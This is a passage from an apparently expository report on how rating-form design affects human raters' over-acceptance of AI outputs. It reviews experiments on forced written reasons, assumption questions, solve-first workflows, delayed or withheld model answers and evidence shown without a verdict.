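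Requiring a separate click for each suggestion made almost no difference on its own. Another 62 students were first asked whether to accept all, reject all or accept some of the suggestions, as in many commercial writing tools, and 32% accepted all of them. Among students who had to click on each suggestion separately, 31% still accepted all eight. When students gave written reasons, the share was 16%, though the difference from the clicking group fell just short of statistical significance.

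It probably matters that students had to give reasons for accepting as well as for rejecting. In Beck's emissions task, where only rejections required extra typing, workers let more wrong figures through. Requiring equal work for both verdicts removes the incentive to accept just to avoid typing.

The reasons students gave were often poor. Those who accepted flawed suggestions wrote "it's reasonable" or "worth adding", or repeated the suggestion's stated benefit, such as better flow. Others relied on a general rule, such as "extra evidence always nice", without asking whether this evidence was real. Students often rejected changes as unnecessary, and some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion.

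Students could also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. The theory was invented, but only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned a factual error. Another 24 said that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, 18 of whom had no other objection. One asked why a proposal should offer evidence against its own side. That student would presumably have accepted an invented theory that agreed with the hypothesis.

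Tao and colleagues cannot say why the requirement worked. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 seconds without, and the extra time alone may have improved their decisions. Being asked for reasons may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad, although a general rise in suspicion should have made them accept fewer of the sound suggestions too.

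Unlike raters, who usually have no stake in the text, the students were judging advice on their own drafts. Half of the suggestions were flawed, many more than a current model would normally produce. The comparison between the groups is still informative, but the acceptance rates are not estimates for ordinary rating work.

### Asking what a plan takes for granted

Asking raters for a reason leaves them to decide what to think about. Ghosh and colleagues tested more specific questions, using outputs similar to those many raters judge. Their 214 participants, recruited through Prolific, reviewed a GPT-4o plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps) that carried over into the draft.

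Participants rated how ready the work was for use, answered any forcing questions, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted a judgment as accurate if the feedback identified the planted error, or correctly found no fault.

The participants fell into four groups. One group answered assumption questions. They chose at least one step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it included that step, either selecting from prepared answers or writing their own. Another group answered what-if questions, naming the most critical step and describing what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds, and the control group just clicked "Proceed".

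Over-acceptance was lowest in the assumption group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference between the two was significant. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that assumption questions reduced over-acceptance most effectively. However, after correction for multiple comparisons, neither kind of question differed significantly from the control on over-acceptance or accuracy. Answering both kinds did not help significantly either, although participants rated the combination as more helpful than either kind alone. The assumption group had only 45 people, who made 135 judgments of faulty work in total, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

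The paper's appendix makes the result harder to interpret. It reports a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, and this model reverses the order of the groups:

| | Order by raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption questions | Highest | 33% |
| Both kinds | Second | 42% |
| Control | Third | 52% |
| What-if questions | Lowest | 58% |

Taken at face value, the model indicates that assumption questions reduced the odds of an accurate judgment to less than half those in the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). But the appendix describes the adjusted results as consistent with the raw ones. It also gives a second p-value of 0.33 for the same comparison, and a correction for multiple comparisons would not normally produce such a large gap.

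The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicts inaccurate judgments. The effects of the tasks are also reversed, with people less accurate on work with planted errors in the raw data but more accurate on it in the model. If the coding was reversed, the adjusted accuracies would be 67% for assumption questions, 58% for both kinds, 48% for the control and 42% for what-if questions. This would match the raw order and suggest that assumption questions did beat the control. But the reversal is inferred from the pattern of results, and Ghosh and colleagues do not mention one. Until this is settled, the experiment supports a comparison between the two kinds of question better than it supports using either.

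Interviews with 12 other people suggest how an assumption question can help. One participant had skimmed the draft about product reviews and did not know how to start checking it. The question led this person back to a specific step in the plan, which seemed to rely on information missing from the source material. Both kinds of question led people back to source material they had skipped or barely read. In Skitka's simulator, students followed wrong directives largely because they had not looked at the gauges, so questions that send raters back to the evidence may address a cause of over-acceptance.

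To answer a what-if question, the rater has to imagine a change in one step and trace its effects through the rest of the plan. Some interviewees found this useful for testing the AI's reasoning, while one complained that it interrupted their thinking. A rater can trace the effects well and still miss a fault in the original plan.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

An interface can also make people reason by giving them part of an explanation and leaving them to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

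Partial explanations reduced over-acceptance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This result fits the effort account better, since a full explanation makes the suggestion easier to check. If the main benefit came from forcing people to fill gaps, partial explanations should have worked better than full ones. People high in need for cognition again gained more from the explanations.

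De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that participants engaged with the cognitive forcing when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the suggestion. This is a problem for designers of rating forms, because raters most need help with items that are too hard for them.

Full explanations may not prevent over-acceptance of text either. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contradicted itself. The results may differ from those of the network task because text explanations are harder to check. People can test a proposed path by adding up the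 lengths of its links, but a fluent paragraph supporting a wrong answer gives them little to test unless it points to outside evidence. Similarly, Jain's fact-checkers did worse when they saw a mistaken assistant's verdict and reasoning, but not when they saw only its search results.

### Whether interruption is enough

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman finds this kind of research somewhat disappointing. She noted on a Columbia University statistics blog that studies of misinformation, computer security and AI advice keep arriving at the same remedy, which is to make people stop and think. Her first reaction is to ask, "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" If a pop-up is enough, researchers were wrong to assume that people were already deliberating, and they learn little from the finding about how people reason with AI. The finding may also hide people's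 different reasons for being thoughtless. She suggests that the harder cases are when people do deliberate but start from mistaken beliefs or intuitions.

Hullman did not regard the objection as decisive. In her view, the problems matter even if the remedy is dull, and if a simple interruption has a large effect, it is better to acknowledge that than to credit an elaborate explanation design that happened to make people pause. A commenter on her post replied that interruption is harder than it sounds, because people spend much of the day on autopilot and do not interrupt themselves.

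The meal experiment gives the objection some support. The wait design asked participants nothing, and the researchers could not distinguish its results from those of the update design, which made people answer the whole question first. The experiment was small, but the delay alone may have produced the benefit. That benefit was limited, since people with forcing still followed 48% of the wrong suggestions and did much worse than people who had no AI.

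Other results suggest that what people have to do during an interruption also matters. Tao's students in the clicking group had to stop and decide eight times, but they accepted everything about as often as students who could approve the whole list at once. Acceptance of flawed suggestions fell only when students also had to give reasons. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, both kinds of question interrupted participants, but over-acceptance was lower with one than with the other.

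The written reasons also support Hullman's point about people who deliberate from mistaken beliefs. Some students thought about an invented theory but rejected it because it disagreed with them, which was the wrong reason.

Hullman's most practical suggestion is to treat a simple interruption as a baseline. The improvement it produces estimates what attention alone can achieve, and a more elaborate design should have to beat it. None of these experiments made that comparison cleanly. Tao and colleagues propose a version of their experiment that would come closest, with a third group who spend just as long writing something unrelated to the quality of the suggestion.

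### Writing the question

On a rating form, "Please explain your rating" is likely to get the kind of replies Tao's students gave. Tao and colleagues recommend prompts that specify what to evaluate, which criteria to use and what evidence to look for before accepting. The table applies this advice to the common weak answers. Its wordings are examples, and a team would need to test its own.

| Weak answer | What is missing | More specific question |
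|---|---|---|
| "It's reasonable" | Any sign of a check | Which statement did you check, and what did you check it against? |
| "Extra evidence always nice" | Whether the evidence exists | Open the cited source. Copy the sentence that supports the claim, or write "not found". |
| Repeats a promised benefit | The rater's own view of this case | What did the user ask for, and which part of the answer provides it? |
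| "Not really necessary" | A specific fault | Which words in the answer make it wrong or unsuitable? |

Suppose a model summarises the minutes of a council meeting and writes that the council approved a larger library budget, when the minutes record only that the finance committee recommended it. A rater asked to explain an "accurate" rating might write "clear and covers the main points". A rater who has to copy the sentence from the minutes that supports the claim will find the recommendation and may notice the difference.

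That question requires someone to know in advance which claim to ask about. A question about assumptions is more general. The form could ask the rater to choose a statement in the summary and say what would have to be true for it to be correct. For the budget, one answer is that the full council had voted. The form would then ask where the minutes record this. This second step adds to the procedure Ghosh and colleagues tested, in which participants named an assumption but did not have to verify it. Without the second step, a rater could name the right assumption and approve the summary without checking it.

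Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4o write the options for each step in advance, a plausible assumption and a distractor, and also let participants write their own in a free-text box. Prepared options make the question quicker to answer. However, if the model that wrote the output also writes the options, it may leave out the assumption that caused its error, so the free-text box is worth keeping.

Raters should have to answer the question whether they accept or reject the output. If only rejections need a reason, raters have an incentive to approve. The wording should also be neutral, because "What is wrong with this answer?" implies a fault and may push raters towards rejecting everything. "What in the source supports or contradicts this statement?" works for both good and bad outputs.

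Placing the question before the final verdict makes sense because the rater can still act on what it turns up, though none of these experiments compared asking before with asking after. A form can also collect a provisional rating first, as Ghosh and colleagues did, to measure how often the question changes a rater's mind. These changes don't necessarily make ratings more accurate. In the raw data, participants who answered assumption questions revised their ratings significantly more often than the control group, but their accuracy was not significantly higher.

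Asking raters one good question is probably better than asking several. In Ghosh's experiment, the group that answered both kinds of question gained nothing measurable from the second, and Tao and colleagues warn against requiring so many justifications that people stop taking them seriously. De Jong expects repeated prompts to lose their effect as people learn to answer them automatically, so a team might ask the question only on items where a wrong acceptance would have serious consequences.

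To test whether the question's wording matters, the team can randomly assign raters to three versions of the form: the existing one, one with the new question, and one with a neutral writing task of about the same length, such as describing the answer's layout. If the neutral task reduces over-acceptance as much as the question does, the gain comes from attention alone, and a simpler interruption may be enough.

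## Having raters answer before they see the model's answer

Raters have usually read the model's output by the time they reach a question on the form, and may already believe it. In a solve-first workflow, they record their own answer before seeing the model's.

### The procedure

Suppose a tenant gives a model her lease and asks how much notice she must give before moving out. The model's answer is under review, so the steps are:

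1. The rater sees the question and the lease, but not the model's answer.
2. She finds the relevant clause, types "60 days", says how confident she is and submits.
3. The form saves her answer and the time she took, then shows the model's answer, which is 30 days.
4. She judges the model's answer right or wrong. Because it differs from hers, the form shows the two side by side and asks her to copy the sentence in the lease that settles the matter.

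If an assistant is suggesting a rating, the rater needs to see the model's answer to rate it, but the form can hide the suggestion until she submits her own rating. The form then shows the suggestion, lets her keep or change her rating, and saves both versions. This prevents the suggestion from influencing her first rating, but a fluent, wrong answer can still mislead her. A team worried about both can have her solve the problem before she sees the answer, then rate the answer before she sees the suggestion, though this adds a step.

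The form should lock the rater's first answer but let her give a different final one. Otherwise, after seeing the model answer "30 days", she could overwrite her own "60 days", and the team would have no record of how the model's answer changed hers.

In most experiments, the person who answered first also settles any disagreement with the model, but *WhoSaidIt*, the annotation project at the language-learning company Duolingo, gave that job to someone else. The team selected texts for relabelling from a large collection of short texts with unreliable labels, such as whether the speaker was a parent or a vegetarian. It chose about two texts where a model disagreed with the old label for every one where it agreed. In each of 11 languages, one trained annotator labelled the chosen texts without seeing the model's labels. A senior expert then made random checks and reviewed selected cases where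 the annotator and a model disagreed. The expert made the final decision but kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

That last rule limits the influence of the model's label on the expert, who sees it. The random checks also matter, because reviewing only disagreements would miss every text to which the annotator and the model gave the same wrong label.

The project had no comparison group, so it illustrates the procedure without testing it. It does suggest that disagreements are worth reviewing. Judged against the final labels, the old human labels often missed about half of the texts that deserved a given label, and in several cases the model had found what people overlooked. The team had picked texts with disagreements, so the miss rate in the whole collection was probably lower. The models also made mistakes, such as taking any mention of "mom" to mean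 that the speaker was a parent.

### Why it should help

A rater who has not seen the model's answer cannot anchor on it. Writing her own answer first also makes disagreement visible. If she wrote "60 days" and the model's answer is "30 days", she has to explain a conflict she might otherwise have missed.

The effort account of over-acceptance is less encouraging. Once a rater has her own answer, accepting the model's saves her no work. But keeping her own answer takes no effort, while changing it means reconsidering a question she has already finished. Answering first could therefore lead raters to over-accept their own answers instead of the model's.

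### Predictions about defendants and borrowers

The largest tests concern forecasts about people, not ratings of text. Green and Chen (2019, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*) recruited online workers to estimate risks on a scale from 0% to 100%. In one experiment, 1,156 people judged how likely defendants released before trial were to be rearrested or miss their court date. In the other, 732 people judged how likely borrowers were to default. Each person read 40 short profiles. One group worked alone, another saw an algorithm's estimate next to each profile, and a third made a prediction, saw the estimate and then predicted again. Three more groups saw the estimate in other forms.

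Each prediction scored 1 minus the square of its error. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.75.

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Estimate shown with the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Solve-first, first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Solve-first, final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Solve-first produced the best human scores in both experiments. Its lead over showing the estimate immediately was statistically significant but tiny. A person who answered 30% for every profile would have done roughly as well, scoring about 0.78 on the defendants and 0.81 on the loans.

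The third row is surprising because these people had the same information about each case as those working alone, and still did better. Green and Chen think the algorithm's estimates on earlier cases had trained them. Around 70% of the advantage of solve-first over working alone was already present before the estimate for the case appeared. Given how well a constant prediction of 30% would have done, people may mainly have learned to avoid extreme predictions. For a rating team, this means first answers are fully independent of the model only at the start of a job. Raters who learn from a model could presumably also pick up its habitual mistakes.

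With solve-first, the algorithm's good estimates influenced people no more than its poor ones. But solve-first did reduce racial bias in people's departures from the estimates. When people saw the estimate at once, their departures were harsher for black defendants than for white ones, by 2.3 percentage points on average. With solve-first, the gap was 0.6 points.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, repeated the solve-first procedure with new participants, who scored 0.770 on defendants against 0.719 for people without advice. No group saw the estimate straight away, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the order from the effect of the advice. Their reanalysis of the earlier data on defendants suggests that answering first gives limited protection against bad advice. In 36% of the solve-first predictions, the person's first answer was more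 accurate than the algorithm's, but seeing the estimate made 32% of those answers worse, or about one in nine of all solve-first predictions.

### Radiologists who kept their first answers

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to decide which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's verdicts together with the image. The other eight made their diagnoses first, then saw the verdicts and could revise. The majority view of at least ten other radiologists served as the correct answer.

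Accuracy was almost the same, at 91% with the verdicts shown at once and 90% with solve-first. The AI alone scored 94%. The errors differed slightly, though. On the findings where radiologists usually agree, and where the reference answers are therefore most trustworthy, the rates were:

| | Over-acceptance | Under-acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts shown at once | 38% | 4% |
| Solve-first | 34% | 6% |

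In signal detection terms, sensitivity barely changed (from about 2.1 to 2.0), while the criterion fell from about 0.7 to 0.6. The solve-first radiologists rejected more of the AI's verdicts, both right and wrong, but were no better at telling which were which. At these rates, answering first would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than about a third of the findings. The comparison was very small, with eight people against eleven, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

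A clearer result is that the eight radiologists in the solve-first group rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of their 10,560 first answers, or about 5% of the first answers that conflicted with the AI's. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of these conflicts, so the radiologists failed to correct most of the errors that the AI could have helped them fix.

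Answering first also did not lead radiologists to seek more second opinions when they disagreed with the AI. When they found something the AI had not flagged, those who saw its verdicts from the start asked for a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. Fogliato and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the radiologists who saw the verdicts from the start thought about them more. A team that wants disagreements to prompt a review should probably send them to a reviewer automatically.

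### When time is short

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) varied when participants could use a chatbot and how much time they had for the task. The 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They read seven documents of mixed relevance and reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. They could ask a GPT-4o chatbot about the documents during the first third of the time, throughout, during the last third or never. The essay score was mainly a count of valid arguments and references to the documents.

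| Chatbot available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did worst, and the gap between them and those who had it from the beginning was significant. Of those who started alone, 38% said they could not use the chatbot effectively. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The overall reversal was statistically significant, but the differences between the 30-minute groups were not, so the advantage of starting alone is only a trend.

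Participants who got the chatbot late scored no higher than those who had no chatbot, but late access made their essays less one-sided. Some who had argued only against the offer used the last 10 minutes to add points in its favour.

Zhi and colleagues had people write essays, not rate answers, and never saw the chatbot misreport a document, so the experiment doesn't measure over-acceptance. Still, with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered the main points of fewer documents than people who never had it, and were worse at judging which sources to trust. Raters need both kinds of knowledge to catch a wrong answer. The experiment also suggests that if a team adds a solve-first step without extending the time limit, raters may have too little time to solve the task or to judge the model's answer.

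### When the model argues against the first answer

Having raters answer first can also fail because of what they see next. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, such as a retired woman of 62 who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A simulated AI was right about 71% of the time, while people working alone were right about 30%.

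One group saw the AI's choice straight away, with an ordinary explanation that listed the reasons for it. Another group made their own choice first, then saw the AI's choice with a contrastive explanation of why it was better than theirs. In the case of the 62-year-old woman, someone who had picked resistance training would read that it may build more muscle but that pilates does more for flexibility.

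Over-acceptance was 59% in the group that chose first and 58% in the group with ordinary explanations. Accuracy was also similar, at 57% and 58%. By contrast, in the researchers' earlier meal experiment, the forcing designs, including solve-first, together reduced over-acceptance. The researchers suggest that an explanation aimed at a person's own choice is more persuasive, and that this cancels the benefit of choosing first. This is plausible but untested, because no group chose first and then saw an ordinary explanation.

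The AI's wrong suggestions may also have contributed, because each was the wrong exercise that untrained people were most likely to pick. Some participants must have chosen that exercise before the AI recommended it. They count toward the 59%, but solve-first had no disagreement to reveal in their answers. Rating teams will have this problem wherever a model makes the same mistakes as its raters, though the locked first answers at least show how often it happens.

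People who chose first also felt less competent and less free in their choices than people who saw a contrastive explanation before choosing. Raters may find it hard to work for long with an interface that keeps showing them why they are wrong.

### How each failure looks in the data

A rater can defeat the procedure by entering an arbitrary first answer just to see the model's. Her first answers will be very quick and less accurate than those of unaided raters on the same items, and she will then switch to the model's answer nearly every time. Pre-filled fields make such carelessness harder to detect. In the X-ray study, the form set the likelihood of every finding to 0% by default, and about three quarters of the estimates stayed there. Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologists were sure that these findings were absent or had left the default alone, an ambiguity that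 blank fields would have avoided.

Raters who defend their first answers spend a plausible amount of time on the task and give decent first answers, but almost never change them. Relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers that a rater corrects when the model is right, helps show whether a rater is being stubborn or using good judgment. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that raters defend their first answers because they are reluctant to waste work they have already done and prefer evidence that confirms their existing view.

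Frequent advice may be another cause of low acceptance. People in Noti and Chen's experiment who saw the algorithm's estimate after every first prediction accepted it 31% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw it only after a random selection of their predictions. Both groups answered first, so answering first cannot alone explain the low rate. Raters may stop paying attention to advice they always get.

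The extra time depends on what raters did before. On a short labelling task, giving a label and then reconsidering it could double the work. With the lease, a careful rater has to find the clause either way, so solve-first mainly adds time for people who would otherwise not have looked. Fogliato and colleagues expected a substantial slowdown, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The times varied so much, though, that the study could have missed a slowdown of more than a minute. Teams should record two times for each item, one before the model's answer appears and one after. Raters who spend only a second or two after it appears are probably not comparing the answers.

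### Items the rater cannot solve

Some raters cannot answer the question, so their first answers will be close to guesses, with low confidence and little agreement between raters on the same item. Even a weak first answer has some value, which we can calculate for a simple case. Suppose a question has seven possible answers, the model is right 70% of the time, and the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the model's and spread evenly over the wrong options.

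| Rater's accuracy alone | How often the two agree | Model right when they agree | Model right when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (guessing) | 14% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% | 25% | 86% | 65% |
| 80% | 57% | 98% | 33% |

When a rater who is right 80% of the time disagrees with the model, the model is probably wrong. Disagreement means very little if the rater is right only 30% of the time, as in the exercise experiment, and she would lose accuracy by insisting on her own answer. Agreement is more informative, because a rater and a model working independently rarely choose the same wrong option out of six. But if the model tends to make the same mistakes as the rater, agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

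The form should let raters answer "I don't know" before they see the model's answer. A guess looks like a judgment in the data, but when a rater chooses "I don't know", the team can see that this rater's approval won't be much of a check and that someone else should take the item.

When no better rater is available, the rater can often do part of the task first by listing what a correct answer must contain. For example, a user might ask for a Python function that removes repeated items from a list but keeps the original order. A rater who cannot write the function can still note, before reading the model's code, that the list 3, 1, 3, 2 should become 3, 1, 2. If the model's function returns 1, 2, 3, she can reject it without understanding how it works. For the lease, she could write down that the answer must give a number of days and cite a clause that applies to tenants, not the landlord.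 There seems to be no published test of whether such lists reduce over-acceptance. They also do not help the rater catch errors in anything she did not think to list.

An interface can also show the rater evidence about each possible answer without revealing which one the model chose. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tried this with people judging whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, while others saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The second group was more accurate and less likely to repeat the model's mistakes, although it was wrong slightly more often when the model was right. A third group saw only the evidence bearing on the hidden prediction, and was wrong in those cases more often than the group with evidence on all three prices. For the lease,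 a form could save the rater from searching by showing the clauses that mention 30 and 60 days side by side, but she would still have to read them to answer which one governs the tenant's notice.

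## Delaying or withholding the model's answer

Solve-first requires the rater to give a full answer to every item. An interface can also withhold the model's answer without requiring one from the rater. With delayed reveal, the model's answer appears only after a fixed wait. Alternatively, the interface can show the answer only when the rater clicks a button. An assistant can also show the evidence it has found but not its verdict.

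During a wait, the rater can only work with what is on the screen. Suppose the form shows the tenant's question and her lease for 30 seconds before the model's "30 days" appears. The rater can look for the notice clause, see whether it applies to the tenant or the landlord, and have a number in mind when the answer arrives. If the form shows only a loading symbol, the rater has nothing to check, and the wait just delays the work. When the wait comes before an assistant's proposed rating, the form also has to show the model's answer.

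### Whether people use the wait

The best evidence for delay comes from simple visual recognition tasks. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports a series of online and in-person studies in which people made judgments with advice from better or worse algorithms, delivered at different speeds to different people. When the algorithm was slow, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less". Designers would want this pattern, because a general change in trust should shift reliance on good and bad algorithms in the same direction.

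However, the improvement was weaker for bad algorithms, which matter most for over-acceptance. A person could also follow a bad algorithm less without identifying its errors, by discounting all its advice, including the advice that is right.

In a master's thesis on these studies, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park (2020) reports that while the in-person participants waited, they often thought about the task, compared their own way of estimating with the algorithm's, and reconsidered both.

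People seem to make little use of the time they spend waiting for a language model. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 American adults used a GPT-4o assistant for three short tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. The system waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing each reply, then displayed the text at a fixed speed. The task description and answer box stayed on the screen, so participants could have kept working. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, only five, all with the nine-second wait, described using it productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan the next question.

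The tasks may explain the difference. Park's participants had to make their own judgment, while Tan's were waiting for material they had asked for, and someone waiting for a slogan has little to check in advance. Rating is closer to Park's task. Still, Tan's result suggests that keeping the item on screen is not enough to make people study it. Tan and colleagues propose pairing the pause with a short prompt, such as "What would you expect the answer to include?" They suggest this for learning software and did not test it, but it would suit a rating form.

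### How a delay changes the impression of quality

A wait can also affect raters who do no checking, because people treat speed as a clue to quality. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In one, 486 people rated the accuracy of sales forecasts on a seven-point scale. Forecasts from a human colleague scored 4.85 when the colleague was slow and 3.34 when the colleague was quick. Forecasts from an algorithm scored slightly lower when it was slow (4.69) than when it was quick (4.91).

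The researchers attribute this to how difficult people think the task is. Participants saw slowness as a sign of effort in both the colleague and the algorithm. But most thought forecasting was hard for a person and easy for an algorithm, and the algorithm's apparent effort did not make it seem more accurate. In two smaller studies, the researchers described some predictions as difficult because little information was available, and people rated the slow ones as more accurate.

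In another study, people rated slow predictions increasingly below fast ones as they gained experience, which matters for raters who see hundreds of outputs. The 236 participants rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, which were either all described as fast or all described as slow. The slow predictions scored 0.44 points lower than the fast ones on the first match and 0.78 points lower on the last.

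In the final study, 200 people picked three of the 12 predictions and earned a small bonus for each one that came true. Each prediction had a response time listed beside it, either about one to three seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds. People chose fast predictions 63.5% of the time, although the researchers had assigned the times at random, so speed did not indicate quality. Participants only read about the response times and did not wait through them, so the experiments show how delay affects people's impressions, separately from any benefit of extra time to think.

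Delays can create the opposite impression with language models. Tan's participants rated the assistant's replies for thoughtfulness on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.76 after a two-second wait, 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds, although the same model wrote all the replies. They also found replies more useful after nine seconds than after two. Their trust in the information did not change measurably. About 31% of those who noticed a delay thought the AI was thinking or processing, while 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits. People may regard writing and advice as harder for a machine than forecasting, which would fit Efendić's explanation, but neither team tested this.

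*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a task much closer to rating. On compar:IA, a website run by the French government, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, much as paid raters do when they compare responses for RLHF. To save money, the site stored earlier answers. When someone repeated a question, the site randomly either had the model write a fresh answer, which appeared piece by piece, or replayed a stored one. The median time was 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer and 0.3 seconds for a replay.

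Excluding ties, a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, although the site's designers had expected faster answers to have an advantage. For the 265 stored texts that received votes other than ties in both forms, the same text won 57% of the time when people watched it being written and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also 12 points more likely to call the replayed text superficial and seven points more likely to call it incorrect, even though the wording was identical. They chose these labels from optional tags when they voted, so they may have been justifying a choice they had already made, but anyone reading the votes would take the labels as criticism of the text.

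When people watched an answer appear, slower answers won no more often. This finding comes from 324,029 conversations, in which answers were sometimes slower than usual for their length because model providers were busy. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points from doubling the wait. Doubling the wait also made visitors less likely to ask another question, by about 1.3 points from a base of 23%, and most of that drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Chen and colleagues found a similar drop in 4.4 million ordinary ChatGPT replies, and their results do not support adding a delay to make answers seem more thoughtful.

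Teams that collect comparisons between two responses should display both in the same way and at the same speed. Otherwise, a model could lose votes because its answers were retrieved from storage.

None of these experiments on impressions measured whether people caught more errors, and a delay could easily raise accuracy without helping raters tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Suppose raters accept 80% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones. A delay then makes every output seem more carefully written, and they accept 90% of the correct ones and 67% of the wrong ones. If nine outputs in ten are correct, accuracy rises from 77% to 84%. But sensitivity (d′) stays at 0.84, and the raters now miss two thirds of the errors instead of half.

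Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* suggests that, because algorithms tend to be accurate, managers could adjust response times so that staff trust the predictions more. That might make sense for staff who reject too much good advice, but it defeats the purpose of a rating job, which is to find out where the model is wrong.

Labelling the delay honestly may reduce the problem. Tan and colleagues warn that a staged pause can mislead people into thinking that a system has reasoned carefully, and they recommend disclosing deliberate delays. A form could say, "The answer is ready. You have 30 seconds to read the lease first." The rater would then know what the time is for and have no reason to think the model spent it working. It is still unknown whether such a notice changes people's impressions. Chen and colleagues propose testing something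 similar by telling half of the readers that software sets the speed of the text.

### Showing the answer on request

With a reveal button, the rater chooses when to see the model's output. She can find the clause first or click straight away. If she is rating the model's answer, she has to click eventually, so she only chooses how long to wait. If the button hides a suggested rating, she can submit her own without ever seeing the assistant's, so some of the team's ratings will be free of its influence.

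There is little evidence for buttons, because Buçinca's meal experiment was too small to distinguish the effect of its button from that of its 30-second wait.

If raters must click a button to see the model's suggestion, comparing ratings made with and without a click can mislead, because raters will probably open the suggestion mostly on hard items. Suppose a rater alone gets 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones right, and suggestions raise her accuracy on the hard ones to 60%. If she opens them only for hard items, she will be right 60% of the time when she clicks and 90% when she does not, so the suggestions will appear to do harm even though they help. A team can avoid this by randomly assigning raters to forms with and without the button and comparing all the ratings from each group.

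### Showing the evidence without the verdict

An assistant can search for evidence and leave the judgment to the rater. Jain and colleagues tested this in their fact-checking study. For each sentence written by Gemini, their assistant listed the factual claims, searched the web for evidence for and against them, and quoted relevant passages. It then explained what the evidence implied and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. The researchers could show or hide each part, and they compared nine displays against a condition without assistance, using a separate group of about 72 raters for each.

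They focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest. To measure confidence, they ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and calculated what share of the rest agreed with the most common verdict. On these 280 sentences, that share was 62% or less, and the most common verdict was right only 60.5% of the time. The table shows how often individual raters were right.

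| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy.)

Raters did significantly better with the quotations alone than without help. Adding the reasoning and verdict improved their performance further where the assistant was right but worsened it where the assistant was wrong. Neither showing the assistant's confidence score nor offering raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy prevented this harm.

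When the analysis treats the verdict as a suggestion in every condition, even where raters couldn't see it, sensitivity was about 0.9 without assistance, 1.2 with the quotations and 1.0 with the full display. The criterion was about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, respectively. The quotations mainly helped raters tell when the assistant was right, while the verdict and reasoning mainly made them more likely to agree with it. Total accuracy was not significantly better with the quotations than with the full display, so the case for withholding the verdict depends on the errors this prevents.

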